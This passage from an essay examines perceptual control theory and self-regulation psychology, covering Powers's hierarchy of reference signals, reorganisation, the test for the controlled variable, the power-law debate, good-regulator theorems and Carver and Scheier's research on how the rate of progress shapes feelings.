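Mansell and Carey cite some support from the lower levels of the hierarchy. People take longer to control a more complex perception, such as a change from growing to shrinking, even when the hand movement that signals it is the same. That fits a hierarchy, though any system that needs more processing for harder judgements would show the same delay. They also describe a 2014 model by the neuroscientist Henry Yin, in which the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control how fast sensed bodily variables change, as in the velocity of a movement. Both lines of work concern movement and simple perception. Nobody has shown in a comparable way that a person's honesty is a signal that the brain compares with another signal.

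### Goals as remembered perceptions

A reference signal has to be the same kind of signal as the perceptual signal it is compared with. The 1960 paper explains this through memory. Each loop records its own perceptual signals, and a higher system sets a goal by stimulating one of the recordings, which the loop then replays as its reference. A goal is thus an earlier perception that the system acts to reproduce. For example, someone who has tasted honey can want that taste again. To want something entirely new, a person would have to combine recordings, and the paper leaves open how the brain selects them.

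The replayed signal can also travel back up, so that the higher system receives the recording instead of sensory input. Powers and colleagues call this the imagination connection. It allows the model to remember, to plan an action without carrying it out, and to dream. It also allows the model to satisfy any goal immediately, because the same recording serves as both reference and perception, so the two always match. A hierarchy that did this all the time would not survive long in a dangerous world. Powers and colleagues therefore suppose that something adjusts the mixture of imagined and present perception, but they say they do not know what it is.

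A father who wants his daughter to be safe wants more than to perceive her as safe. He would refuse a comforting delusion, even one that kept all his perceptual signals matched to their reference values. A control theorist can explain the refusal by saying that the father also controls how reliable his information seems to him, and that the offer disturbs this perception. But if someone deceives him and he never finds out, every signal matches and he still has not got what he wanted. If his goal is a state of his perceptual signals, the theory has to say that he has got it, just as a thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor has no error while the room goes cold.

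### What sets the highest goals

If each loop gets its goal from a higher one, the top loop must get its goal from somewhere else. Powers, Clark and McFarland proposed that a second system supplies this goal, and modelled that system on Ashby's homeostat. The later theory calls it the reorganising system. It senses vital variables, which Ashby called essential variables, including the physiological states behind drives such as hunger. The reference levels for these variables must be inherited, since the system has to work before the organism has learned anything.

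This system's output is the rate at which the brain's connections change. When a vital variable departs from its reference level, connections begin to change at random, and the larger the error, the faster they change. Some changes alter how the infant or animal acts, or what it can perceive. If one of them reduces the error, reorganisation slows and the latest arrangement stays in place. An arrangement that helps repeatedly becomes a lasting part of the hierarchy.

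In reinforcement theory, the cause of behaviour is the reward, which strengthens the behaviour that produced it. Powers and colleagues point out that a rat rewarded for pressing a lever with its left paw may next press with its right, or back into the lever. They conclude that the rat has acquired a control system for getting food rather than a particular movement. They also cite an experiment in which rats had to get all their food by pressing a lever. The rats ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram required 20 presses or 1,000, so they went from about 400 presses a day to at least 20,000. This is good evidence that rats vary their behaviour to maintain their intake, but it does not show whether random rewiring gave them that ability.

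The theory's advocates have described the topmost references in different ways. In the abstract of an article in *Science*, Powers stated that the highest-order reference levels are inherited. In a 1991 email discussion published as *Competition, Morals, Religion, and Science*, the psychologist Richard Marken said that only reorganisation driven by error in the vital variables sets the highest references. In the same discussion, Powers wondered whether a level above system concepts was now forming in human beings and trying out random references on the level below. One can reconcile the first two statements by distinguishing the vital variables from the top of the learned hierarchy. A person inherits a reference level for body temperature, but reorganisation must have produced goals such as being a Catholic or a Dodgers fan (Marken's examples), since nobody inherits them.

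As an account of causes, this ends the regress. The chain of goals stops at inherited reference levels, which natural selection can explain without anyone having set them as a goal. But the last link differs from the links below it. The woman in the café moves her tongue in order to say a word, and a loop varies the movement until the word comes out right. No loop adjusts her honesty to keep her blood sugar steady. At most, honesty survived in her because her vital variables stayed near their inherited reference levels while she was honest. If she asks why she should be honest, the theory can explain how her nervous system came to be this way, but it includes no further aim that honesty serves. Marken accepted this, and thought that people take their system concepts on faith because at the top there is "no more of 'you' left" to adjust them.

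Inherited reference levels specify what an organism defends, but they don't explain what makes its goals worth having, because the same question arises about the levels themselves. The 1960 paper says that when the vital variables are at their reference levels, the organism is operating optimally "as far as the N-system is concerned", using its early name for the reorganising system. It adds that some things, such as radiation damage, harm the organism without changing any of the signals that this system senses. The paper therefore relies on an idea of harm that the reference levels do not define.

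Hunger strikers also raise a difficulty. Their vital variables move far from the inherited levels, so reorganisation should speed up and might change the principle behind the strike. Some strikers give up, but others die with the principle intact. A control theorist can reply that random change may not produce the right connection in time. That may be true, but the 1960 paper gives no time scale for reorganisation, so it is hard to say how long a striker would have to hold out to count against the theory.

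### Two loops and one variable

In a hierarchy with many loops at each level, two loops can conflict if they control the same variable to different references. Suppose a heater set to 22 degrees and a cooler set to 18 share a room that would be at 20 degrees with both switched off. Each has a loop gain of 99. The room stays at 20, so each device has an error of 2 degrees, which it multiplies by 99. The heater supplies enough heat to warm the room by 198 degrees, and the cooler removes the same amount. On its own, the heater would bring the room to 21.98 degrees by supplying only enough heat to warm it by 1.98 degrees. The conflict makes the heater work a hundred times as hard without warming the room. Tighter control makes the conflict worse, since with a gain of 9 the heater would work only ten times as hard as it would alone.

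If the heater and the cooler, like real devices, have limits and can each change the temperature by at most 30 degrees, both run at full power and cancel each other out. When the weather then turns one degree milder, the room warms by the whole degree, as if it had no temperature control. This is what Powers and colleagues mean when they write that conflict takes both systems out of useful service. Their own example is a person who wants to be good and believes that a good person is both firm and accommodating. The systems for these two aims send different references to the same lower system. The lower system settles on a compromise without difficulty, but both higher systems are left with a lasting error.

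A little reorganisation usually resolves a conflict between goals, but not always, as when someone feels bound to stay with an abusive partner out of love and for the children's sake, and also bound to leave for safety. Powers traced much psychological distress to conflicts like this. In a 1972 draft chapter in *Living Control Systems II*, he argued that insight is not enough to end one, and that the person has to experience both desires at the same time, along with the unpleasant feelings that come from pursuing both. The method of levels, a psychotherapy that grew out of this idea, uses questions to move the client's attention from the struggle up to the higher goals that drive it. The theory assumes that reorganisation tends to follow attention, and that a conflict ends for good only if the change happens at the level that sets the contradictory goals.

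Mansell and Carey, who both advocate the method, report that it can achieve a larger effect per session than equivalent therapies. That would be a reason to use it, but it is weaker evidence for the theory, because talking about what one ultimately wants may help for reasons unrelated to control loops.

The account also gives no direct guidance on how a conflict should end. Reorganisation stops when control returns, and the partner's conflict would disappear if either the wish to stay or the wish to be safe went away. A control theorist can say that the loss of the wish to be safe wouldn't last, because violence would keep disturbing the vital variables. That is plausible for beatings, but less clear for a partner who is only humiliated, and who might settle into the humiliation with every loop under control.

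### Powers on right and wrong

Powers stated his views on what makes principles good most directly in an email discussion, *Morality from an HPCT perspective* (Powers, 1993), where the H stands for "hierarchical". He described moral principles as generalisations that people maintain because they tend to produce a certain kind of society, one in which everyone respects the will of others. A person who breaks contracts soon finds nobody willing to make one. If murder were an option for everyone, nobody would be safe. Powers objected to resting morality on God's commands because a command gives you no reason "in your own understanding" to obey it.

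On this account, a principle is a controlled perception that serves a system concept. In the preface to *Living Control Systems*, an earlier collection, Powers describes a system concept as an attitude or world view. He says it is the coherence someone sees in a body of principles, and that it also determines which principles belong there. In 1993 he called a person's system concepts "the person's own highest goals".

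In his 1991 contribution, Powers explained why such goals do not feel like choices. He supposed that a person is normally aware of the world from one level of the hierarchy and cannot see the levels above it. The reference signals from those levels show up only as a sense that some things are fine and others need changing. For example, someone who looks at a square with one bulging side wants to push that side straight. "The definition of OK and not OK is given, not chosen," Powers wrote. He speculated that the story of Moses receiving the commandments records an early human experience of principles arriving from a level that people could not yet observe.

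This suggestion applies to evaluative judgement as well as to religion. If Powers is right, judging a thing to be good may be only how a higher reference signal appears to someone attending from a lower level. A defender of the regulation view could use this to explain why people think valuing involves something beyond regulation. But Powers offered it as a metaphor and said he did not know what it was a metaphor for. It also fits some evaluative judgements poorly. A smoker may feel strongly that he needs a cigarette and judge, after thinking it over, that it would be better not to have one. The felt need and the judgement would both have to be reference signals, and the theory would then need to explain why only one is his judgement.

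Marken drew a more modest conclusion from the same theory. He wrote that for a control system, "right" means "matching a reference signal", and that the theory implies nothing about which principles are best, though he thought it could rule some out. He argued that slavery is a poor basis for a society because slaves are control systems too and will always try to regain control of their lives, so their owners waste effort holding them down. This gives slaveholders a practical reason to stop, but the reason would disappear if they found a way to hold people with less effort. Another participant, Chuck Tucker, proposed that people should respect one another because human beings are self-regulating systems. Many people would agree, but he added this obligation to the theory himself.

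Powers's account has the same difficulty one level up. He wrote that a clear system concept would keep people from adopting principles that are "not viable for all", but whether it would depends on the concept. A gang leader can have a clear, coherent concept of a world in which the strong rule, and can choose principles of loyalty and revenge that maintain it well. Powers plainly thought such a world would be worse, since he praised principles that improve life for "even the least and weakest". Within the theory, though, this praise is either a report of his own highest reference signals or a judgement that the theory does not explain.

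Powers's 1988 essay *The Good, the True, and the Real* opens with a related problem about truth. Some cyberneticians had adopted the idea that people construct the reality they experience. Powers admitted that he had "added my share to the confusion", but he mocked those who welcomed the idea as a release from mathematics, logic and experiment. He did not think that being confined to our own perceptions makes every theory as good as any other, because an experiment can contradict a theory that its author likes. In his writing on morality, the nearest equivalent is the test of whether a principle works, meaning whether it maintains the society or the kind of person that someone already has as a highest goal.

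## How can an observer find out what a system is controlling?

Perceptual control theorists use an experiment called the test for the controlled variable. The observer guesses which variable the system is controlling, disturbs it, and works out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it moves that far, the system is not controlling it, and the observer needs another guess. If it moves much less, the observer checks whether the system's action opposed the disturbance and whether the system can sense the variable. Even if both are true, the guess may need revising, because several variables can hold steady together.

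Suppose a woman in a driving simulator is following a lorry. Both vehicles are travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, and she is 50 metres behind, a time gap of 1.8 seconds. She might be controlling her speed, the distance or the time gap. The observer first adds a headwind that acts only on her car, then removes it and slows the lorry to 80 kilometres an hour.

| Variable | At the start | Headwind: predicted with the pedal held still | Headwind: observed | Slower lorry: predicted with the pedal held still | Slower lorry: observed |
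|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 km/h | Falls to 80 | 100 | Stays at 100 | 80 |
| Distance | 50 m | Keeps growing | 50 | Falls to 0 in 9 seconds | 40 |
| Time gap | 1.8 s | Keeps growing | 1.8 | Falls to 0 in 9 seconds | 1.8 |

The headwind doesn't distinguish between the guesses, since all three variables hold steady. When the lorry slows, nothing disturbs her speed directly, yet it drops by 20 kilometres an hour, so she must be using speed to control something else. The distance changes less than predicted but settles 10 metres shorter than before. Only the time gap returns to its old value. The best guess is now that she is controlling the time gap, with a reference value of 1.8 seconds. To check this, the observer can hide the lorry from her while its speed varies, and the gap should then drift.

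### Four cursors and a strip of cardboard

Powers reported six demonstrations along these lines in 1978. A practised participant held a pivoted stick (the handle) and watched a bar of light (the cursor) on a screen. A computer set the cursor's height by adding the handle's position to a slowly changing random number. The participant could detect this number, the disturbance, only through its effect on the cursor. A typical run lasted a minute.

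| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold the cursor level with the centre of the screen | The cursor typically strayed by about 2 per cent of full scale, and the handle's movements mirrored the disturbance |
| Hold it at some other height | The same result, around the height the participant chose |
| Move it in a slow, regular rhythm | When the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm and the handle's movements became irregular |
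| Hold it steady while the handle's effect varies, up to three times as strong at the edges as in the middle | The error stayed at about 2 per cent, and most participants noticed nothing different |
| Hold any one of four cursors steady, each with its own disturbance | The chosen cursor stayed in place and the other three wandered |
| Hold some other aspect of the four cursors constant | Most people were baffled at first, but eventually managed to keep two cursors level, for example, or three in a straight line |

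Powers judged the rhythm by eye, which he admitted was not good enough for serious work. The task with four cursors tested the method more strictly. The handle moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other, so an observer couldn't tell from its movements alone which one the participant had chosen. Powers calculated how much each cursor would have varied if the handle's movements had been unrelated to the disturbances, and compared this with how much it did vary to get a stability factor, which is zero for an uncontrolled variable and negative for one that behaviour stabilises. The factor was typically between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor, and close to zero for the others in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard ended the control, while covering the others had no effect.

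### Why action correlates poorly with the controlled variable

The correlation between the disturbance and the handle was normally above .99, although the participant couldn't see the disturbance. The controlled cursor normally correlated below .1 with either of them. Uncontrolled cursors often had higher correlations, up to .8.

As with the heater and the weather, the correlation between handle and disturbance is high because the handle has to cancel the disturbance to keep the cursor still. The low correlation between handle and error is harder to explain, because in a purely proportional thermostat even a tiny error would rise and fall exactly with the heat. Powers's data suggested that the handle's position depended on the error accumulated over time, as in what engineers call integral action. The error at a given moment then determines how fast the handle is moving, but not where it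 is. The handle passes through the same position with opposite errors on the way up and on the way down, so the correlation over a whole run is near zero.

An uncontrolled cursor is not protected in this way, so the handle moves it. If its disturbance is independent of the chosen cursor's and equally large, its correlation with the handle will be about .7.

A standard analysis would therefore discard the controlled cursor as irrelevant to the behaviour, although the disturbance could reach the participant only through it. Powers concluded that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down". That goes too far, because an experimenter who varies the disturbance and records the handle has still found a causal relation. The mistake, which Powers called the behavioural illusion, is to treat the shape of that relation as a property of the person. When he varied how strongly the handle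 moved the cursor, the curve relating handle to disturbance was the inverse of the curve he had programmed into the computer. He also gave the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. The head turns exactly as far as a passing insect moves because of the geometry of sight, even though the bird's nerves may work unevenly.

Powers and colleagues later made similar demonstrations available as computer programs. In one, a ball drifts sideways, changes shape and tilts under three almost unrelated disturbances. A slider moved with the mouse affects all three properties, and the participant picks one to hold constant for a minute. The program almost always identifies the chosen property from the correlations, and the mouse movements correlate best with the two properties that the participant is not controlling.

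Another program has the participant trace a red square with a white dot. The program changes how the mouse moves the dot, so the hand has to travel in an almost perfect circle. Participants feel that they are moving the mouse in a square, even after they learn that their hand is moving in a circle. Someone who watched only the hand would wrongly conclude that the participant was trying to draw a circle.

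In the basic tracking task, a person follows a moving target with the mouse. In an example published by Powers and colleagues, the person's tracking error was 10 per cent of the target's range. A feedback model fitted to the run reproduced the person's mouse movements with an error of 3.6 per cent, so it must have reproduced some of the person's mistakes. The model includes a delay of about 133 milliseconds between seeing and acting. Without the delay, the model's error rose to 6 per cent.

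The program had fitted the model's constants to the same run, which makes a close match easier to get. If the constants describe the person, they should stay similar across that person's runs and differ between people. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (Parker, Tyson and colleagues, 2017) reports results of this kind.

### People who were told to control something

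Participants in these experiments hold a variable steady because someone has asked them to. For example, in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) asked sixteen undergraduates to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in an animated display. People can also do long division when asked, so the ability to control a variable on request does not by itself show that the brain consists of control systems.

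With four cursors, the participants chose what to control, and the test identified it. This is good evidence that the test works but weak evidence that all behaviour is control, which would have to be tested on subjects who have had no instructions. Powers suggested giving free food to an animal that has to press a lever for its meals. If each pellet takes n presses, a loop that controls the rate of feeding should produce n × (reference − free pellets) presses. For example, a rat that gets 20 pellets an hour by pressing 10 times for each should drop from 200 presses to 150 when it is given 5 free pellets an hour, and stop pressing when it is given 20. Powers reported that animals do stop at about the predicted point. However, a well-fed animal might stop pressing on almost any theory, so the steady decline before that point is a stronger test.

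### Darts, high jumps and the speed of nerves

A dart player plainly wants to hit the bullseye, but she cannot correct the dart in flight. If a gust blows it sideways, nothing opposes the gust, so the test would suggest that she is not controlling where the dart lands.

In *Closed Loop*, Hans Blom and Powers (1993) argued about cases such as throwing a dart. Blom, a control engineer, pointed out that control does not require feedback and engineers prefer to do without it when the system is predictable and disturbances are small. Earlier in the exchange, Powers had argued that a thrower can control the felt acceleration of the arm until release, and can change the reference for that feeling between throws. The observer would then have to run the test over many throws. If a steady draught carries the darts 5 centimetres to the left and they are back in the bullseye ten throws later, the player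 is controlling where they land, though not during any single throw.

Blom's better example was a high jumper who wants to jump as high as possible. When she beats her own record, she has no earlier perception of that height to reproduce. The test also gives an awkward result, because she would not jump less hard on a springier floor to get back to her usual height. A control theorist can say her reference is set far out of reach, so the error is always large. But then no disturbance could reveal the reference's value, and "as high as possible" describes her goal better than any number.

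Blom also described a room with a heater set to 20 degrees and an air conditioner set to 22. An observer who warmed this room from 20.5 to 21.5 degrees would meet no resistance and might conclude that nothing was controlling the temperature. Similarly, a child who keeps away from a hot stove will accept any distance that is great enough. The observer therefore has to apply large disturbances in both directions before ruling a variable out.

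Powers showed in 1978 that delay alone does not prevent tight feedback, contrary to the more general complaint that nerves are too slow for it. If a system with a loop gain of 30 moved its output all the way to the value set by the current error after each delay, it would overshoot further every time, like the hand of the patient with purpose tremor. The system settles if its output instead moves less than 2/31 of the way at each step, and settles fastest at 1/31. This answers the complaint for slow tracking, but not for movements that end before the first correction could arrive.

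### More than one model can fit

Two descriptions of a controller can fit every observation equally well. Suppose the driver in the simulator has a loop for distance, with a reference value of 50 metres. It sets her speed at 100 kilometres an hour, plus 2 for each metre beyond 50 and minus 2 for each metre short of it, so at 40 metres her speed is 80. A loop that sets the speed needed to be 1.8 seconds behind the lorry also gives 2 kilometres an hour for each metre of distance, so the two loops always agree. An observer could not work out from any disturbance to the car or the lorry whether her reference is 50 metres or 1.8 seconds. The observer might be able to work it out from a change in her goal, if she began to follow more closely and the observer could see which number had changed.

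Other theories also fit tracking data. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* reanalyses data from three people who followed a blurred, moving blob with a cursor. In its preferred model, a person estimates the blob's position from uncertain vision and then weighs accuracy against the effort of moving. A separate task without tracking also provided estimates of each person's visual uncertainty, and this model's estimates came closer to them than those of a model that ignored effort. The preferred model also uses feedback, so the result is consistent with the claim that people track by feedback. But it suggests that they trade accuracy against effort, which a reference value alone does not describe.

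### The power law of movement

When people draw an ellipse, the hand slows down in the tight bends. Its speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the radius of curvature, the radius of the circle that best fits the path at that point. On an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, this radius is eight times as large at the middle of the flat sides as at the ends, so the hand moves about twice as fast at the middle of the sides. Researchers have found similar relations in walking, in speech movements of the tongue and in crawling fly larvae, and many took this power law as a clue about how nervous systems plan movement.

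Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, defended their claim of the previous year that the law is a case of Powers's illusion. Researchers calculate speed and radius from the same recorded positions, and the standard formula is R = V³/D, where D is another quantity calculated from the velocity and acceleration. Rearranging it gives

V = D^(1/3) × R^(1/3)

This holds for anything that moves along a smooth curve. If an analysis leaves out D, and D is unrelated to R, the exponent is automatically one third. Marken and Shaffer concluded that the law is a product of the mathematics and that researchers had overlooked the purpose of the movement.

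Their critics replied that the formula leaves D free to vary. A car that goes round an oval track at constant speed satisfies the formula, but its speed does not depend on the curvature, because D shrinks by exactly enough to offset any growth in R. The power law therefore also requires D to stay roughly constant, which could be false. *Comments on Marken and Shaffer* (2018) notes that the measured exponent is often near 0.33 but sometimes far from it.

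An earlier experiment also counts against a purely mathematical explanation. In *Drawing ellipses in water*, Catavitello, Ivanenko and colleagues (2016) had ten people draw ellipses in an empty tank and in the same tank full of water. When people drew freehand on the bottom of the tank, the average exponent was 0.32 in air and 0.27 in water. The formula is the same in water, so the difference must come from the forces on the arm or from how people respond to them.

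Even so, an observer should not infer that the person aims at the power law. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, a robot arm followed a reference point that moved round an ellipse at constant speed. At low speeds the arm kept close to the reference speed. At the highest speed its movements followed the power law with an exponent of about one third, although the reference did not specify this. Marken and Shaffer were right that a regularity in behaviour may be a side effect, but here it came from the arm's limits rather than from the algebra.

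*Biological kinematics* (Fraser, Di Luca and Cook, 2025) says the origin of the law is still unsettled and lists neural planning, the mechanics of the body and statistical illusion as possible explanations. It also warns that common ways of analysing the data can produce the law where it does not exist. For example, adding 2 millimetres of random noise to the positions can make simulated ellipses drawn at constant speed appear to obey it. Some published confirmations may therefore be artefacts, though for a different reason from the one Marken and Shaffer gave.

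### What successful regulation lets an observer infer

If a system keeps a variable steady, an observer might infer that it contains some knowledge of its surroundings. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem on this in 1970, titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". By "model" they meant that the regulator's behaviour mirrors the system's in simplified form. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof does not support the title's full claim, because it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Researchers have also built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model.

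Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, in which the model consists of beliefs that an observer can attribute to the regulator. For example, suppose a heater warms a room by one degree a minute when on and lets it cool by one degree a minute when off. It switches off when its sensor reads 21 and on when it reads 19. Once running, it cycles through four states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. If the observer has decided that any temperature from 18 to 22 is good, the heater counts as a good regulator because all four states are within that range and each leads only to another of the four.

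The observer can then use the cycle to attribute beliefs to the heater. The room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, so the observer attributes the belief "19 or 20" to it in that state, and "20 or 21" when it is off. Suppose the heater is on and the sensor then reads 21. A person reasoning from the same evidence would conclude that the room is at 21. The heater switches off, so the observer now attributes the belief "20 or 21" to it, which is vaguer than the person's conclusion but consistent with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator can be interpreted this way.

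Such an interpretation may be trivial. For example, a doorstop that holds a door open has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. The theorem also does not help an observer discover a goal, because the observer supplies the good range at the start. The same heater would be an equally good regulator if the observer chose a range of 10 to 30 degrees. The test for the controlled variable is more informative, since it can show that the heater opposes a change from 20 degrees to 25.

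Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, showed how to check whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs on which it acts optimally, given a particular decision problem. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, use only the system's outward behaviour. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Their observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, which is more than any series of disturbances could reveal. The observer pairs the system with an imagined environment that includes a success signal. If no other behaviour would give a higher chance of at least one success in that environment, the observer may attribute to the system the goal of succeeding and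 the belief that it is in that environment.

Every system meets this standard for some environment, because all behaviour is optimal if success is certain whatever happens. A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a system meets this requirement for some environment if and only if its behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. One direction of the proof relies on the fact that, for any deterministic system, there is a possible environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. A falling stone could thus have the goal of doing exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for detecting agents from their behaviour alone.

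The beliefs attributed in this way can also change sensibly as evidence comes in, but the observer has to update them as if the system had not yet succeeded, whether or not it has. The same reasoning applies to a castaway who needs only one ship to notice him and cannot tell whether one already has. Even if he is probably safe, he should plan as if nobody has seen him, because his next action matters only if that is true.

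McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework does not identify which attributions are better, and they suspect that the answer lies in a system's limits. Their example is a driver without memory who needs the second exit to get home but cannot tell whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. He does best by behaving randomly. Tossing a coin at each exit gets him home one time in four, and no other strategy does as well.

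The no-go result is less damaging to the test for the controlled variable than it may appear, because the test is restricted to variables in the system's actual surroundings, not an environment the observer invents, and most of the observer's guesses can fail. The test identifies a variable and its reference value, sometimes with a few rival descriptions. This does not settle what attitude, if any, lies behind the behaviour. The driver might keep 1.8 seconds behind the lorry because she is afraid of a crash, because an examiner is sitting beside her, or out of a habit she has never thought about. The test would give the same result in all three cases, and also for an automatic cruise control keeping the same gap.

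## How does self-regulation psychology use reference values to explain motivation?

Unlike an automatic cruise control, a driver who keeps 1.8 seconds behind a lorry because she fears a crash has a feeling about how she is doing. From the early 1980s the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier used feedback loops to explain why people try harder, ease off or give up, and they later extended the account to feelings. Their loops have the same parts as Powers's, and higher loops also set the references of lower ones. But Powers looked for signals in the nervous system, whereas Carver and Scheier mostly studied goals that people can write down when asked.

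"Be" goals, near the top of their hierarchy, specify the kind of person someone wants to be. "Do" goals, below them, are the activities that make someone that kind of person. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* reduces their nine levels to three for everyday health: improving one's health, walking 10,000 steps a day, and taking a particular walk. The higher goal becomes apparent when something blocks the lower one. Suppose two colleagues both walk 10,000 steps a day, one to be healthy and the other to win an office bet, and both hurt a knee. The first may take up swimming instead, but swimming wouldn't help the second win the bet.

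Carver and Scheier also described loops that move a person away from a reference, such as a teenager's wish not to be like his parents. Action in such a loop enlarges the gap, so the loop has no natural stopping point. They suggested that an ordinary loop, which reduces the gap between a person and a reference, usually takes over, as when the teenager finds a group of friends he would like to resemble. It isn't clear that avoidance needs a separate kind of loop. A child who keeps away from a hot stove could be running ordinary negative feedback in which only distances that are too short count as error.

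### Feeling as a report on the rate of progress

In 1990 Carver and Scheier added a loop that monitors how fast the distance to a goal is shrinking. The loop compares this rate with its own reference value, the rate the person expects or wants. A person whose progress is slower than the reference feels bad and tries harder, while one whose progress is faster feels good and can ease off.

Suppose two students are each writing a thesis of 100 pages.

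| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Pages left on Monday | 90 | 12 |
| Pages expected this week | 5 | 10 |
| Pages written this week | 8 | 4 |
| Pages left on Sunday | 82 | 8 |
| Actual rate minus expected rate | +3 | −6 |
| Predicted feeling | Good | Bad |

Nadia is about ten times as far from her goal as Tom, but she is the one who feels good. The distance loop works to reduce d, the number of pages left. The rate loop measures how much d fell during the week and subtracts the expected fall. The feeling has the opposite sign to the error defined for the thermostat.

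Tom could also feel better without writing faster, by coming to expect 4 pages a week. Carver and Scheier thought expected rates do shift this way, but slowly, after repeated shortfalls or successes. The kind of feeling depends on the kind of goal. Slow progress towards something desirable brings frustration or anger, while slow progress away from a threat brings anxiety. Getting away quickly brings relief.

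In this model, feeling good is also a sign of error, and the loop acts to remove it, just as a thermostat cuts the heat in a room that is too warm. People would therefore tend to give up some of the pleasure of being ahead, although many theories of motivation assume that they seek as much pleasure as possible. Carver later argued that this makes sense for someone with several goals. Nadia can spend the time she has gained on her neglected tax return, so she finishes the thesis later than she might have but does well enough at both.

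### Is it the speed or the shortfall?

Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, independently reached a similar idea. Earlier research had found that satisfaction depends on how good an outcome is and how far it is from a reference level. Hsee and Abelson proposed that it also depends on how fast the outcome changes. In one study, they asked people to compare imagined histories, such as a rise in class standing from the 30th percentile to the 70th over three weeks or over six. People thought the faster rise would satisfy them more, and even preferred a small, fast improvement to a larger, slower one. When outcomes got worse, they preferred a slow fall.

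These answers show what people expect to feel, which may differ from what they would feel. Satisfaction also depends on the level reached, so Nadia may still be bothered by her 82 remaining pages in a good week. A questionnaire study, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, found that speed counted for more when the question described the outcome as a change, and when people wanted the outcome for its own sake.

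Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002) measured mood in people who believed they were getting better or worse at a task. Participants worked through six blocks of an ambiguous task and received made-up scores. Everyone scored 50 per cent in the last block, but some had risen to that score, some had fallen to it and some had stayed level. Compared with the level group, mood improved in people whose scores had risen and worsened in those whose scores had fallen. The people with rising scores had been told of fewer successes overall, so total success cannot explain why they felt better. Hope might explain it, though, because a rising score suggests that the next one will be higher still.

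Beck, Scholer and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Trade-off between Speed and Accuracy*, point out that in most of the earlier research the bad feeling could come from the prospect of failure, because someone who is moving slowly is also less likely to arrive on time. They describe two earlier experiments in which some participants slowed down halfway through a task, while others lost part of what they had done but kept their speed. The experimenters set the losses so that both groups were equally likely to finish. Frustration persisted in the people who had slowed down but faded in those who had lost progress.

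For a stricter test, Beck and colleagues kept the computer's delay the same for everyone and changed only what people had reason to expect. Ninety-two students worked out the salaries of fictional lorry drivers for 5 cents per correct answer, and could stop whenever they liked. Each time they asked for a piece of information, the computer took two seconds to show it. Half had practised with the same delay and half without any. Those who had practised without it rated the task more frustrating, at 3.71 on a seven-point scale against 2.81 in the other group.

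This result supports the model, but not strongly. The students in the slower-than-expected group also read a message blaming the delay on a fault in the program, and faulty software annoys people for reasons other than slow progress. There is also only weak evidence that the link is specific to frustration. Beck and colleagues found no differences in 25 other feelings, but they held those feelings to a stricter standard. They accepted a difference in frustration if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 times in 100, and required less than 2 times in 1,000 for the other feelings. The difference in frustration, at about 4 in 100, would also have failed the stricter standard. Frustration did not make the students work harder either, perhaps because a 5-cent reward wasn't worth the effort. One measure of frustration was linked to less effort, and the other had no clear link to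 effort.

Fast progress does not always please people either. In *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect*, Phan and Beck (2020) ran two experiments, with 147 and 179 people, in which participants were practically certain to finish both of their tasks. Those who made fast progress on the first task expected more time for the second, which made them happier only if they thought the second task would be enjoyable or well paid. A clerk who finishes early and knows that more filing awaits him is ahead of his expected rate, so on the simple version of the model he should be pleased. The model could be extended to include his other goals, such as avoiding filing, but then his feeling would no longer reflect his progress on any one goal.

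### Easing off after success

Carver and Scheier's model predicts that people try harder when they fall behind and ease off, or coast, when they do well. Coasting is the better test of the model because few people would be surprised by the first prediction. Fulford, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit*, tested the coasting prediction on goals people chose for themselves. Twelve participants had bipolar disorder but were not in an episode of mania or depression, and twelve had never had a mood disorder. Each chose three goals, and three times a day for 21 days they rated their effort, their progress and the progress they expected by the next report, all on scales from 0 to 4.

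The researchers analysed three consecutive reports at a time. They subtracted the progress people expected at the first report from the progress they had made by the second, then looked at how effort changed between the second and the third. Effort then fell by an average of 0.34 points for each point of progress above expectations, and rose by an average of 0.25 for each point below.

| Group | Change in effort per point of extra progress | Change in effort per point of missing progress |
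|---|---|---|
| No mood disorder | −0.50 | +0.16 (not statistically reliable) |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.19 | +0.34 |

The difference between the groups was statistically reliable only after extra progress. Fulford and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain how mania starts. If success doesn't lead a person to ease off, one success may lead to ever greater efforts. Each group had only twelve people, so the finding is tentative but worth testing further.

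The overall pattern may have a more ordinary explanation. A man might work unusually hard one morning because his boss has cancelled a meeting, make more progress than he expected by midday, and return to his usual effort in the afternoon. The analysis counts this as easing off after success, although he would have worked less that afternoon anyway. Some of the goals could also be finished for the day. The interviewers gave the example of spending an hour a day of "quality time" with a son. If a father has spent that hour by lunchtime, no feedback loop is needed to explain why he spends less time on the goal in the evening.

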